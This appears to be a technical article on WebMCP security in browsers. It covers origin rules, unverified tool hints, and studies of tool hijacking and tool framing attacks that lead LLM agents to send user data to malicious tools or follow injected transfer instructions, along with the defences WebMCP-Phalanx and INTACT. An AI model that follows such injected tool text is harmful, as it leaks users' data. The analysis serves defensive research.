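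The third rule is a permissions policy, a browser mechanism through which a page controls which features, such as the camera and location, it and its frames may use. WebMCP's feature is named `tools`, and its default value is `self`, which covers the main page and any frames with the same origin. A frame from another origin can't use the feature unless the page that embeds it adds `allow="tools"` to the frame.

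That permission can be tied to one origin. In web-platform-tests' *Permission policy enforcement*, a page allows a frame from origin B to use tools, and the frame registers one. The page then navigates the frame to origin C, where an attempt to register a tool must fail. The same file tests a frame with no `allow` attribute. The browser must prevent that frame from listing tools and from calling a tool using a plausible but fabricated description.

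### Which origins may see and call a tool

A frame that has permission to use WebMCP can use another origin's tools only if both origins opt in. A script that registers a tool can list other origins in `exposedTo`, and only documents from those origins or the tool's own origin may see or call it. A document that wants tools from another origin must also list that origin in `fromOrigins`.

Let *o*(*d*) be the origin of the document asking for tools, and *o*(*t*) the origin of the document that registered tool *t*. Let *E* be the tool's `exposedTo` list and *F* the asking document's `fromOrigins` list. If the permissions policy lets the asking document use WebMCP, the browser includes *t* in its answer when

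*o*(*d*) = *o*(*t*), or both *o*(*d*) ∈ *E* and *o*(*t*) ∈ *F*

Both sides must therefore agree before a tool crosses an origin boundary. Suppose a partner's gift-finder runs in a frame on the shop's page, so the shop adds `https://partner.example` to the `exposedTo` list of its search tool. The rules then apply as follows.

| Who | Can register tools | Can see the shop's search | Can call it |
|---|---|---|---|
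| The shop's page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A frame with the shop's origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cross-origin frame without `allow="tools"` | No | No | No |
| A cross-origin frame with `allow="tools"` that the shop has not named | Yes | No | No |
| The partner's frame, with `allow="tools"` | Yes | Yes, if it asks for the shop's tools | Yes |
| The browser's agent | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |

If the shop forgot the `allow` attribute, naming the partner in `exposedTo` would have no effect, because the browser would refuse the frame's request for a list of tools. Access is also one-way. The shop's page could use a tool from the gift-finder only if the partner named the shop in that tool's own `exposedTo` list.

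The shared web-platform-tests also cover two less obvious cases. In one, a page contains two frames from different origins, and the first exposes a tool to the second. The tool is visible to the second frame but not to the page that contains them both. In the other, a frame exposes a tool to the page around it. The tool is visible to that page but not to a window the page opens. Exposure is therefore limited to a page and its frames, and does not extend to pages in other tabs.

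In the draft, `exposedTo` limits only what other web pages can do. The browser collects tools from every frame for its agent without checking it. If the shop lets an advertisement's frame register tools, the agent sees both the advertiser's tools and the shop's, even though neither company's page can see the other's. Khushal Sagar, another participant in the group, said in April that all agents would mix tools and that neither the frame nor the page around it could control this.

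The group argued about the consequences at the same meeting, according to W3C's minutes. Johann Hofmann worried about a bank that offers tools for making transactions. A malicious site could embed the bank's page in a frame and, without calling the tools itself, try to get the agent to call them by using prompt injection. Hofmann called this close to a violation of the same-origin policy and wanted tools in embedded pages to be hidden by default, even from the agent. Farolino replied that an attacker could already trick a user into doing the same things by hand, and hoped that sites with tools would be careful about which sites can embed them. Yoav Weiss proposed showing tools to agents but not to other origins.

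The group settled on `exposedTo` combined with the permissions policy, and Chrome's defaults are close to what Weiss proposed. Those defaults do little for Hofmann's bank, because the `allow` attribute protects a page from its frames, and here the attacker controls the outer page and can add the attribute. The bank has to protect itself, either by forbidding other sites to embed it or by not registering tools when it is in a frame. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that sites with secrets often forbid embedding.

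### A page whose origin cannot be written down

The rules depend on comparing origins, and some pages have an opaque origin, an internal value that matches only itself. For example, a site may run risky content, such as a file uploaded by a user, in a sandbox that replaces the site's own origin with an opaque one. When a script reads an opaque origin as text, the browser returns "null", and according to WHATWG nobody can recreate the original value from that.

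An early version of web-platform-tests' *WebMCP Opaque Origin Tool*, which browser makers have since expanded, loads a page with an opaque origin and has it register a tool. Registration succeeds, and the tool appears when the page requests a list of tools. When the page calls the tool through WebMCP, the browser must reject the call, even though the page registered the tool itself.

A comment in the test explains why the browser refuses the call. To call a tool, a script passes back the description it got from the list, which must include the tool's origin. For an ordinary page, the origin is an address such as `https://shop.example`, which the browser can compare with the page's real origin. For every sandboxed page, it is "null", so the browser cannot use it to check whether the caller and the tool belong together. If the browser allowed the call, one sandboxed page might be able to pass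 for another.

Tools made from forms behave the same way. In web-platform-tests' *WebMCP Opaque Origin Declarative Tool*, the sandboxed page's form registers as a tool, but the browser immediately rejects a call to it.

Refusing is the safe choice, and the page loses little because its scripts can still run their own function directly without WebMCP. But these tests cover only calls from a page's scripts. The browser's agent gets its tools by a different route, in which the draft identifies each document by an internal number, so the tests do not show whether an agent could call the sandboxed tool. If an agent recorded origins as text and labelled data from two unrelated sandboxed pages "null", a system like SOPGuard would also treat both as coming from the same origin.

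### Hints from the site

The browser can enforce all of these rules because it can identify each document's origin. It has no similar way to determine what a tool does, so WebMCP relies on hints, which are true-or-false statements that a site makes about its own tool. The browser copies these hints into the registry without checking them, and any hint the site omits counts as false.

| Hint | What the site states by setting it | What an agent may reasonably infer | What does not follow |
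|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | On a site the user trusts, the agent may need fewer confirmations | That the call keeps the user's data private |
| `untrustedContentHint` | The result includes text that the tool's author does not vouch for | The agent should handle the result with extra care | That results without the hint are safe |
| `consequentialHint` | The call does something significant or hard to reverse | The agent should ask the user first | That tools without the hint are harmless |

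The spring drafts had at most the first two hints. The group discussed a third, for consequential actions, in May, according to its chair, Kostiainen (2026), and Chrome's guide now includes it. A fourth, `debugging`, marks tools for developers so that ordinary agents can ignore them, and has little to do with security.

An agent can safely believe the second and third hints when a site sets them, because they only make the agent more careful. If a shop wrongly marks its review tool as untrusted or its checkout as consequential, the user loses only a little time. But too many such warnings would make users pay less attention to them.

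The absence of these two hints is much weaker evidence than their presence, because a programmer may have forgotten them and an attacker would leave them out. "Untrusted" also means untrusted from the tool author's point of view, so an attacker whose tool returns injected text he wrote himself could truthfully omit that hint. An agent should therefore treat the output of all tools as untrusted and use the hint only to add further precautions.

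`readOnlyHint` carries more risk because setting it can make an agent less careful. Chrome for Developers recommends it to help agents decide when to ask for confirmation. If a script marks a tool for placing orders as read-only, an agent that trusts the hint might place an order without asking. Google's demonstration extension always trusts hints, to show developers their effect. A general browser agent should not do the same, because it will visit sites whose owners have reasons to lie.

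A tool correctly marked read-only can still leak data. Chrome for Developers gives the example of `getFavoriteProducts`, which reveals something about the user to any origin allowed to call it. Information can also leave through the tool's input. Suppose the agent reads about a medical condition on an insurer's site and then uses a shop's search tool to find products to treat it. The tool's `readOnlyHint` is accurate because the search changes nothing, but the shop learns about the condition. The agent therefore needs to check the input, as SOPGuard does when an agent types text into a page. The proposal for Chrome's trial leaves this check to agents, which should pass sensitive information between origins only with the user's consent.

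The May draft also included a function, `requestUserInteraction`, that a running tool could call to ask the user for confirmation, but the editors had not yet written the steps that a browser should follow. Asking for confirmation would help an honest shop avoid mistaken orders, but it would not restrain a dishonest site, which could leave the call out of its tool.

### Scripts that share an origin

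The April discussion of frames began with an issue about third-party scripts in the main page, which Weiss had titled "Protecting tools from 3P scripts in the top-level context". The group adopted a rule about which origins may use a tool. This rule does not restrict an advertising script in the shop's own page, because the script has the shop's origin.

Such a script can register its own tools, as well as list and call the shop's. Leaving `exposedTo` empty does not block this access, because the visibility rule already allows it for scripts from the same origin. Lee and colleagues have tested what a script can do with this access.

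The shop cannot use the permissions policy to exclude only the advertiser's script, because the policy applies to whole documents. Turning `tools` off for the page would also disable the shop's search. Moving the advertisement into a frame would bring it under the rules, but scripts that have to work with the page itself, such as analytics scripts, often cannot be moved. The ban on duplicate names does not help the shop, because the first script to register a name keeps it.

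Cloudflare's switch is a harmless example of the same ambiguity. If Cloudflare adds a search tool to the shop's page and the shop's programmers add another, both run in the shop's document, and the registry lists `https://shop.example` as the origin of both. The registry has no field for the script that registered a tool or the company that wrote it, so a tool from the advertiser's script reaches the agent under the same origin.

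## What happens when another script changes the tools

Any script on a shop's page can add tools to those the page offers an agent, or interfere with the existing ones. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, June 2026) measures how agents behave when an attacker uses this access. It assumes the attacker has taken over a script the site loads from another company, such as an advertising kit. The paper comes from the group that designed WebMCP-Phalanx.

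The attacker wants the agent to call a malicious tool and pass it data from the user's task. Lee and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. In one, tool hijacking, the attacker changes the tool list so that a malicious tool appears under a legitimate tool's name. The agent then calls the malicious tool even when it chooses the correct name, so better judgment by the model would hardly help.

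In tool framing, the attacker leaves the shop's own tools in place and adds another, with a name, description or hint that makes it look like a normal part of the job. This works only if the model relies on that text. Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes criticism of WebMCP from the developers of WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari. They object that agents still choose tools by names and descriptions that nobody can verify.

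### Four tasks, three models

Each of the four test tasks needed three legitimate tools. The mildest task was to search a knowledge base for articles on AI safety and save the most relevant one. The other three were to email managers a report on the week's sales, pay for the items in a shopping cart using a coupon, and update a computer's graphics driver. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

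Lee and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and sent task data to the attacker's server. The tool forwarded data as soon as the agent called it, so in practice every call counted as a leak. They scored task completion separately, so one run could be both a completed task and a successful attack. Without an attack, the agents completed most of the tasks.

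| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking: replacing a tool | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Hijacking: taking the name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Framing: misleading description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Framing: very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
| Combined attack | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

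Each model's figure seems to rest on 40 runs, ten per task, so a gap of two or three points amounts to a difference of one run. The paper defines the combined attack inconsistently, in one place as hijacking plus a misleading description and in another as a misleading description plus a read-only hint. The combined attack's results resemble those of framing, which fits the second definition better.

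### Leaks behind a finished task

Framing usually gives the user no sign that something went wrong, whereas an agent that stalls halfway through a checkout does. With the plain misleading description, the attack succeeded in 59 per cent of runs and the agent completed the task in 81 per cent. These figures add up to 140 per cent, so in at least 40 per cent of runs the agent did what the user asked and also sent data to the attacker. The sales report arrives in the managers' inboxes, and the user has no reason to look for a second recipient.

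Lee and colleagues attribute the low completion rates to how they built their malicious tools, which broke the workflow at the first step. A tool that returned believable results would probably let the agent carry on, and the user would then see a finished task in both cases. Hijacking is therefore not necessarily easy to spot, and the researchers did not test whether real users notice either attack.

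### Differences between models

Hijacking nearly always worked, but the success of framing depended heavily on the model. With the very long description, Claude finished the legitimate work in all 40 runs and never called the malicious tool. Lee and colleagues suggest that the padding, more than a thousand words of official-sounding text about compliance, may have made Claude less likely to call the tool. The attack succeeded against Gemini slightly more often with the long description than with the short one.

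The paper also reports results for two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate of the plain misleading description fell from 74 per cent on these to 59 per cent on the newer models. The rate fell from 75 to 38 per cent for Claude but rose from 72 to 78 per cent for OpenAI's model. Hijacking succeeded every time on the older models and almost as often on the newer ones, so there is little reason to expect the next generation of models to prevent it.

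Timing also mattered in a separate test, where replacing a tool always worked if the attacker finished before the agent started and never worked at three later points. Framing grew weaker as the task went on. Lee and colleagues say the main experiment differed because the replacement followed a preset trigger during the task, and that it succeeded because the agent had not yet called the legitimate tool. This doesn't fully account for the difference, since two of the three later points also came before the agent's first call.

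### The read-only hint

Browsers do not verify the read-only hint, so it matters how much models rely on it. In another test, Lee and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied parts of the malicious tool. A misleading description alone led the agent to use the malicious tool in 93 per cent of runs on average. The read-only hint alone did so in 87 per cent, and the two together did so in every run. Misleading text in the input format worked every time on Gemini and never on GPT-5.4 or Claude.

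The figure for the hint may partly reflect the malicious tool's name, which sounded like a routine office procedure. The neutral tool used for comparison, which no model called, had a different name. The researchers acknowledge that a suggestive name can attract calls by itself, so the test can't separate the two effects. When they tried an attack based on the hint across all four tasks, it succeeded in only 6 per cent of runs. They attribute the gap to the strength of the signal. The results suggest that the hint can add to a tool's apparent legitimacy, but its effect alone remains uncertain.

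### How closely the test resembles a real browser

The test used a real web page, but WebMCP came from a polyfill, a script that imitates a feature the browser lacks. The agent was a separate program that connected the page to the three companies' models, so it had none of the confirmations, critics or classifiers that Google puts around Gemini in Chrome. Repeating the test on Chrome's built-in version would need a different set-up. According to The DropTimes' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support*, that version requires an open tab and does not support headless use (running without a visible browser window).

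Some of the results probably carry over. An attack that takes a tool's name first relies on the draft's ban on duplicate names. Replacing a tool is less certain to work. In the spring draft by the Web Machine Learning Community Group, a script withdraws a tool using a signal it supplied when registering the tool. An attacker's script would need that signal, and Lee and colleagues assume it can get it. On a real site, that depends on how the programmers wrote the page, although scripts that share an origin can often reach each other's data.

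Framing depends more on the model than on the browser, since the built-in version also passes tool descriptions to the agent unchecked. Chrome (2026) lists tool definitions with hidden instructions as one of two kinds of attack that agent developers must address. A finished product would add its own instructions and filters, but the study can't show how much they would help. Chrome's limits on origins would not help much, because the malicious tool has the same origin as the shop.

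The success rates, including the 94 per cent for leaks, also apply only once an attacker is already running code in the page. Such an attacker could steal data even with no agent present. An agent adds its interaction history, which may contain data from other sites that no script on the page could read. The four tasks did not test this, because their data, such as sales figures and a shopping cart, came from the site's own tools. The study therefore shows that agents will hand data to a malicious tool, but not how much more an attacker gains than from an ordinary script attack. The driver task is also artificial, since browsers do not let a web page install a driver.

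### The WebMCP group on overwritten tools

The group that writes the WebMCP draft discussed overwritten tools three months before the study appeared. François Beaufort had pointed out that `provideContext`, an early method for supplying tools, let a script overwrite tools the page had already registered. Brandon Walderman, one of the draft's editors, proposed dropping the method. According to W3C's minutes, the group agreed to do so on March 5, and Farolino, who was already removing the method from Chrome, saw no controversy.

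Two weeks later, the group discussed how scripts should withdraw tools. W3C's minutes record an agreement that nobody should be able to unregister a tool that they did not register. Victor Huang preferred withdrawal by name, which is easier for programmers, particularly on shopping sites that add and remove tools as the customer moves through the site. But any script that can list the tools can see their names. The group chose to make scripts pass back the whole tool definition, which the browser would compare part by part. The editors had replaced this with the signal by the spring draft. Any script that holds the signal can withdraw the tool, so the browser still doesn't check which script is making the request.

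At the same March meeting, Johann Hofmann worried that an advertiser's frame could register a tool and present it as the real checkout tool, which is tool framing, though he didn't use the term. Farolino replied that the surrounding page should have to opt in before a frame could offer tools, and the group later adopted permission rules that require this. In April, according to W3C's minutes, Hofmann raised a related danger, the "rug pull", in which a helpful tool gradually starts sending harmful content to the page that trusted it. He thought agents would need their own protection against this.

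The rules for frames don't cover scripts in the main page. Farolino had explained this difficulty in February, when the group considered letting sites choose which agents could use their tools. According to W3C's minutes, Farolino said browsers could not enforce such a choice with the same-origin policy because "it is all first-party script". The same reasoning applies to overwritten tools.

The security section of the spring draft was still empty. By August, a W3C participant had circulated a draft analysis of the threats to WebMCP, according to W3C. The group also planned to host an official polyfill, which could make WebMCP available in more browsers. But a polyfill is a script in the page, so other scripts there may be able to tamper with it in ways that a registry inside the browser would prevent.

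### Four recommendations and two trial defences

Lee and colleagues make four recommendations for WebMCP, and tested simple versions of two of them.

| Recommendation | What it would require | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Bind a tool's identity to its origin | A permanent internal identifier, tied to the tool's origin, its document or frame, and the script that registered it. The agent checks this as well as the name. | In part |
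| Keep tool state consistent | If a tool changes or disappears, the agent drops its plan or checks the tool again before calling it. | No |
| Limit data sent to third-party tools | Tools declare which data they use and where they send it. Third-party tools get no sensitive data by default. | In part |
| Log registrations and calls | A record of every registration, withdrawal, change and call, with the user's consent for risky actions such as payments. | No |

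Checking tools for changes would help when an attacker replaces one during a task, but not when the malicious tool was there from the start. A log could show the user where the data went after a task that seemed to go well, but it would not prevent the leak.

The researchers defended against hijacking by recording each tool's origin at registration and rejecting any later tool with the same name from a different origin. They defended against framing by intercepting calls to third-party tools and restricting the data those tools could receive. Attack success fell to zero in all five rows of the results table, and task completion stayed about the same. The agents still called the target tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. A browser may therefore be able to protect users even if the model remains easy to mislead.

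The unchanged completion rate is less reassuring for sites that rely on outside tools. All the legitimate tools in the test belonged to the site, so the test could not show what would happen to a useful third-party tool that needs the user's address or order number.

Lee and colleagues simulated the origin check in the program between the agent and the page. In a real browser, a check that compares only origins would accept tools from both the shop's script and the advertiser's. Rejecting later tools with the same name would also protect the attacker's tool if it was registered first. The group's written recommendation goes further than the trial by including the source of the script that registers a tool, and their WebMCP-Phalanx is an attempt to have the browser record that source.

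## Binding each tool to the script that registered it

The WebMCP draft has no field identifying the script that registered a tool. WebMCP-Phalanx, which Lee and colleagues published in August 2026, gives every tool an owner but does not add such a field. Its browser layer controls who may change a tool, monitors what the tool does and assigns it a trust level. A second layer uses language models to inspect the tool's text.

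The design assumes the same attacker as the group's June study, a compromised advertising or analytics script that runs with the page's origin. The script may load before or after the site's own code. Lee and colleagues exclude browser extensions, which run with different privileges.

### A capability for each tool

When a script registers a tool under Phalanx, the browser stores the tool where page scripts cannot reach it and gives the script a capability. A capability is an unforgeable token whose holder may perform a given action, whoever the holder is. Here the action is replacing or removing that one tool. If *k*(*t*) is the capability the browser issued for tool *t*, a request to change *t* that comes with token *c* succeeds only when

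*c* = *k*(*t*)

The browser does not ask who is making the request, just as a cloakroom attendant hands a coat to whoever has the ticket.

For example, a shop's script might register a tool named `checkout` and receive capability A, while an advertising script on the same page registers `gift_offers` and receives capability B.

| Script | What it tries to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser's | Remove or overwrite `checkout`, using B | Refused |
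| Advertiser's | Change or remove `gift_offers`, using B | Allowed |
| Advertiser's | Register a new tool, `express_checkout` | Allowed, with a new capability |
| Advertiser's | Register `checkout` before the shop does | Allowed, and the shop's registration fails |
| Advertiser's | Remove `checkout`, using a leaked copy of A | Allowed |
| Shop's | Remove `gift_offers`, using A | Refused |

The shop has to keep capability A where other scripts on the page cannot read it. It also has to avoid the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. If the shop's code includes a function that removes tools on request, and the advertiser's script can call that function, the script can remove `checkout` without holding A.

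The last row shows a drawback for honest sites. Ownership protects every registrant equally, so a shop that finds a malicious tool on its own page cannot remove it through the registry. The shop would have to stop loading the script that registered the tool.

### Results for removal and overwriting

Lee and colleagues' attacks that removed or overwrote a legitimate tool succeeded in all 20 runs without Phalanx. None succeeded with Phalanx, because the browser layer returned an error for each attempt. In a related attack, the legitimate tool's response got through in all 20 runs with Phalanx and in none without it. The researchers also tried to forge capabilities and failed every time. These outcomes depend on a fixed rule rather than a model's judgment, so they should not change when the agent runs on a different model.

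As in the June study, the prototype was a JavaScript polyfill rather than native browser code, so it ran in the same environment as the attacker's scripts. To protect itself, it had to load first and save copies of the browser's built-in functions before another script could alter them. Lee and colleagues argue that their results are therefore conservative, since a real browser could secure the interface before any page script runs. That argument is reasonable for the ownership check, but it gives little indication of how often the attacks would succeed in a real browser without Phalanx.

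The 20 out of 20 baseline probably overstates the danger for a site that keeps its controllers private. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's spring draft bans duplicate names, so an attacker has to remove a tool before replacing it. A script needs a separate object, the controller, to trigger the signal that removes a tool, so access to the controller works much like a capability. A script may also leave out the signal when it registers a tool, and the draft then offers no way to remove that tool while the page stays open.

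At its March meeting on withdrawing tools, the WebMCP group also considered having registration return an object with its own removal method, which would be even closer to Phalanx. The option the group chose required programmers to pass a tool's definition back to remove it, but according to W3C's minutes, Walderman pointed out that they often write the definition directly into the registration call and keep no copy. Farolino agreed that only the returned object would solve this, but worried that no existing web interface used such a pattern.

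### Origin tags, page changes and observed behaviour

Three other parts of the browser layer supply information about each tool. The first adds an origin tag whenever an agent asks for the list of tools. The browser takes the tag from its own records, so a page script cannot fake it. The tag would distinguish a tool in a partner's iframe from one in the shop's page, but not `checkout` from `gift_offers`, because both would carry the shop's origin.

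The second part removes tools that no longer belong to what the user sees. Many sites are single-page applications, which use a script to replace the visible content instead of loading a new page. A customer may move from the catalogue to the cart while the browser keeps the same document open, along with every tool registered in it. Under Phalanx, each tool declares a scope of either `session` or `navigation`. The browser monitors the functions that these sites use to update the address bar, and when the view changes, it removes every tool with `navigation` scope.

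This helps an honest site keep its tool list current, but the registering script chooses the scope, so a malicious script could choose `session` to keep its tool registered. Removing a tool also frees its name. If the shop registers `checkout` only while the cart is open, an advertising script that is already running could register its own tool under that name before the customer returns to the cart.

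The third part compares a tool's behaviour with its declaration. While a tool runs, the browser watches for changes to the page and for several kinds of outgoing network traffic. If a tool declared read-only sends a request, the browser lowers its trust level and reports the new level in the tool's result and in later tool lists. The agent can then avoid the tool, but the first request has already gone out. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that the monitor may fail to identify which tool changed the page when a tool's work continues in the background.

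Ordinary read-only tools may also need to send data. A shop can truthfully mark a catalogue search as read-only because it changes nothing, but the search has to send the query to the shop's server. A browser that counted every such request as a violation would treat the search as untrusted after its first use. The group's June paper recommended that tools declare where they send data, which would let the browser distinguish a request to the shop from one to an unknown server.

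### Green, yellow and red tools

The browser combines this information into one of three trust levels.

| Level | When the browser assigns it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The tool has a valid capability and behaves as declared | The agent may call it directly |
| Yellow | The tool has a valid capability but declares that it changes the page's state | A language model briefly checks its text first |
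| Red | The tool has no valid capability, or the browser has seen it break its declaration | The system quarantines or blocks it, or asks the user |

Only red tools can trigger a request for the user's confirmation. Lee and colleagues limited requests this way to avoid wearing users down, but they did not test the confirmation window.

A tool without a capability is supposed to be red, whatever it declares about itself. This never happens to a tool registered by a script with the page's origin, because the browser gives a capability to every script that registers a tool. That leaves only the tool's declaration, which its author writes, and its behaviour, which the browser sees only after the agent has called it. A checkout tool that accurately declares its effects would therefore start at yellow, while a malicious tool declared as read-only would start at green.

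Lee and colleagues measured how much the labels help by themselves. They placed injected instructions either in a tool's description or in its returned result, with 80 runs for each. Attacks through descriptions succeeded in 69 runs with no defence and 71 with the labels. The researchers attribute the small increase to labels that marked malicious tools as trusted, though a difference of two runs could easily be chance. Attacks through returned results succeeded in 42 runs without the labels and 38 with them. The browser assigns the label at registration, before the tool has returned any text.

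### The cross-page test

Clearing a tool removes it from the registry but leaves its earlier output in the agent's interaction history. To test whether that matters, Lee and colleagues had a tool on one page return text directing the agent to make a bank transfer. The agent then moved to a second page, where its real task was to send a different payment.

| Condition | Attack success | Task completed |
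|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 100% |
| Attack with no defence | 80% | 95% |
| Clearing the old tool | 70% | 80% |
| Clearing the old tool, with the rest of Phalanx | 0% | 100% |

The completion figures in the second and third rows correspond to 19 and 16 of 20 runs, so the fall in attack success from 80 to 70 per cent is a difference of two runs. Clearing the tool may have had no effect on the attack. The agent had already read the instruction, so it did not need to call the tool again.

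Fewer runs completed the task after clearing, but Lee and colleagues do not attribute the drop to clearing. In every failed run, the agent still relied on the earlier page's false claim about an audit and stopped to ask the user to confirm the invented transfer instead of sending the real payment.

The remedy gives a tool's output the same lifetime as the tool. When the browser clears the tool, it also invalidates the trust labels on everything the tool returned earlier. The agent's software then has no valid label marking that text as coming from a trusted tool, even if the text remains in the history. With this change, attack success fell to zero and the agent completed every task.

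The last row of the table also appears to include Phalanx's text inspection, which in other tests stopped most attacks delivered through returned results. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from invalidating labels.

Expiring labels may also be inconvenient when a task legitimately spans two views. A customer might want the agent to read an order number in one view and enter it in a complaint form in the next, but the system would have to treat the number as untrusted. If the agent compresses its history, the software would also have to track which parts of a summary came from the cleared tool. SOPGuard's database keeps that kind of record.

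### Possession without identity

The paper's abstract describes the capability as binding a tool to the party that registered it. The discussion of the results states more precisely that a capability proves a script still holds the token from registration, but not which script it is or who wrote it. Lee and colleagues note that a native browser would issue a token to a malicious partner's script on the same terms as to the site's own code.

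Ownership therefore stops a script from tampering with another script's tools, but not from offering harmful tools of its own. Phalanx's ownership check would have allowed the misleading tools in the June study's framing attacks.

A second gap is that the first script to register a tool name still keeps it, and under Phalanx that script also receives a capability. If the advertiser's script registers `checkout` first, the ownership rule protects the attacker's tool. Similarly, a shared browser test from web-platform-tests checks that when two forms on a page have the same tool name, the browser registers only the first.

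A site can reduce the danger by registering its tools before it loads any outside scripts. This is harder for tools that depend on data from a server or appear only in certain views, because outside scripts may already be running when the site registers them.

### Script provenance from the browser

Lee and colleagues ask for two additions to WebMCP to close these gaps. One would have the browser record which script registered each tool. Scripts can fake identification done within the page, so the researchers want the record to come from the part of the browser that compiles scripts, which page code cannot alter.

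*Identifying Extension-based Ad Injection via Fine-grained Web Content Provenance* (2018) had already proposed a browser that tracks the source of each element on a page and shows users which outside party, such as an extension, changed it. The paper argues that the browser should do this because web security already depends on trusting the browser.

Cookies have the same ownership problem as tools. *Least Privilege Access for Persistent Storage Mechanisms in Web Browsers* (2024) explains that a third-party script in the main page can read or change the site's cookies, including one that records whether the visitor consented to tracking. A site can hide a cookie from scripts, but only by hiding it from its own scripts too.

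*CookieGuard* (2024) presents a browser extension that records the domain of the script or server that created each cookie. The extension stops third-party scripts from using other parties' cookies, but gives the site's owner access to all of them. Access depends on where a script came from, so there is no token to leak. If a browser applied the same policy to tools, the shop could remove `gift_offers`, which Phalanx does not allow. However, the extension cannot reliably identify inline scripts, because their code is part of the page and has no address of its own.

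*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) applies script provenance to browser agents. Its system, INTACT, credits each page element to the script that created it and records which scripts later changed it. INTACT runs its own code before the page's scripts start, and wraps the functions that scripts use to build a page so that each call records its caller. It identifies each script by its company's domain, its address and a digital fingerprint of its content. When one script generates another, INTACT traces the new code back to the script that created it. If INTACT can't identify the script behind a change, it treats the change as untrusted.

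Iqbal used this system to measure how much third-party content is missed when a browser identifies content by origin. On 1,270 landing pages visited in September 2026, the browser's usual information attributed an average of 10 per cent of a page's elements to third parties, while INTACT attributed 22.7 per cent. The usual method missed 58.7 per cent of all third-party elements and more than 90 per cent of those that accept text or submit forms. None of these elements was a WebMCP tool, but scripts also register tools by making a call, so a browser could presumably attribute tools in the same way.

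INTACT's recording code runs in the page's JavaScript environment, where a hostile script could alter it, which is the weakness Lee and colleagues warn about. Iqbal assumes that no script does so. The threat model also excludes attackers who run scripts in the main page, because they could do their damage without an agent. INTACT's results therefore do not show that its records would survive attacks of the kind Phalanx is designed for.

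Moving the recording into the browser would remove that weakness, and earlier research suggests this is practical. Iqbal cites AdGraph, a modified browser that tracked how scripts built pages and slowed page loading only slightly. VisibleV8 records script activity inside Chrome's JavaScript engine, and its changes to the engine were easy to maintain across ten versions of Chrome.

At least one mainstream browser already applies different rules to scripts on the same page. PPC Land's *Safari 26 tracking changes to impact marketing measurement* reports that Safari prevents scripts known for fingerprinting (identifying visitors by the characteristics of their devices) from storing long-lived cookies and limits the device information they can access. Safari applies these restrictions based on its own classification of a script, regardless of whether the site's owner trusts it.

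### Declaring which scripts a site trusts

The second addition lets a site declare which scripts it trusts. The browser could not determine this even from a perfect record of where the scripts came from. Lee and colleagues compare the declaration to a Content Security Policy.

In the earlier example, the shop could list its own scripts and leave out the advertiser's. The browser would know which script had registered `gift_offers`, find that the script was not on the list and mark the tool red. It could also use the list to reserve the name `checkout` for the shop. The two additions depend on each other, because a list of trusted scripts is of little use if the browser cannot tell which script is registering a tool.

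Lee and colleagues tested neither addition. Results from INTACT suggest what a browser would get wrong with provenance alone. INTACT trusts the site's own content and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party. Its plans included third-party steps in 112 of 1,091 ordinary tasks. In 22 of these, the supposed third party was another domain belonging to the same site, such as `samsclubimages.com` for the retailer Sam's Club. Another 58 involved privacy-consent dialogs from outside providers, and 32 involved embedded services such as calendars and video players. A declaration from the site could have resolved the first 22, and perhaps many of the others.

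A list of trusted scripts would still miss some attacks. Some sites copy outside code onto their own servers, and the browser would then record that code as the site's own. An attacker might also compromise a company that the site has good reason to trust. The browser would correctly record that the company's script registered the tool, and the tool would pass the check.

A legitimate script can also pass on text written by someone else. Iqbal gives the example of an insurance comparison site where one insurer's script displays promotional text submitted by outside brokers. INTACT attributes that text to the insurer instead of the brokers, but still treats it as third-party content. If the comparison site's own script fetched and displayed the text, INTACT would treat it as the site's content. Iqbal suggests marking a script as tainted once it receives data from a third party, but has not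 built this. A shop that filled in its tool descriptions from a supplier's product feed would have the same problem, because the browser would correctly record that the shop's script registered the tool.

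## Checking what a tool says after its origin is known

Even if browsers recorded the source of every script perfectly and every shop declared which scripts it trusts, a genuine, correctly labeled tool could still return malicious instructions. For example, an agent might call a shop's own review tool to find out whether a pair of boots leaks, and one of the fifty customer reviews it returns might contain an injected instruction. Chrome's guidance for agent developers calls this a contaminated output, meaning a response from an otherwise trustworthy site that includes malicious instructions in third-party data, such as user comments.

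An origin label records where text came from but doesn't show whether the text will manipulate the model. An attack may come from the shop's own tool even when an unfamiliar partner's tool returns harmless text. A tool's description can also influence the agent before any tool has run, because the agent has to read the description to decide whether to call the tool.

Limits on length help a little. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to keep each tool description under 500 characters and each result under 1,500 so that their tools don't trigger agents' guardrails. An agent that enforced the first limit would have rejected the 1,203-word description that Lee and colleagues tested in June. But their plain misleading description worked more often than the long one, and catching a short malicious description requires checking its content.

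### A model that reads and a model that acts

The second layer of WebMCP-Phalanx divides the agent's work between two language models. A quarantined model reads text the page supplies but cannot call tools, while a privileged model carries out the user's task and can call them. Lee and colleagues ran both on the same underlying model so that any improvement would come from the division of work rather than from using a more capable model to inspect the text.

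In the boots example, the two models would work as follows:

1. The shop's script registers the review tool, and the browser gives it a trust label.
2. The quarantined model reads the tool's description and input format, looking for instructions aimed at the agent.
3. If it finds none, the privileged model sees the tool and may call it.
4. The tool returns the reviews, and the quarantined model reads them before they enter the privileged model's memory.
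5. The privileged model receives the reviews only if they pass.

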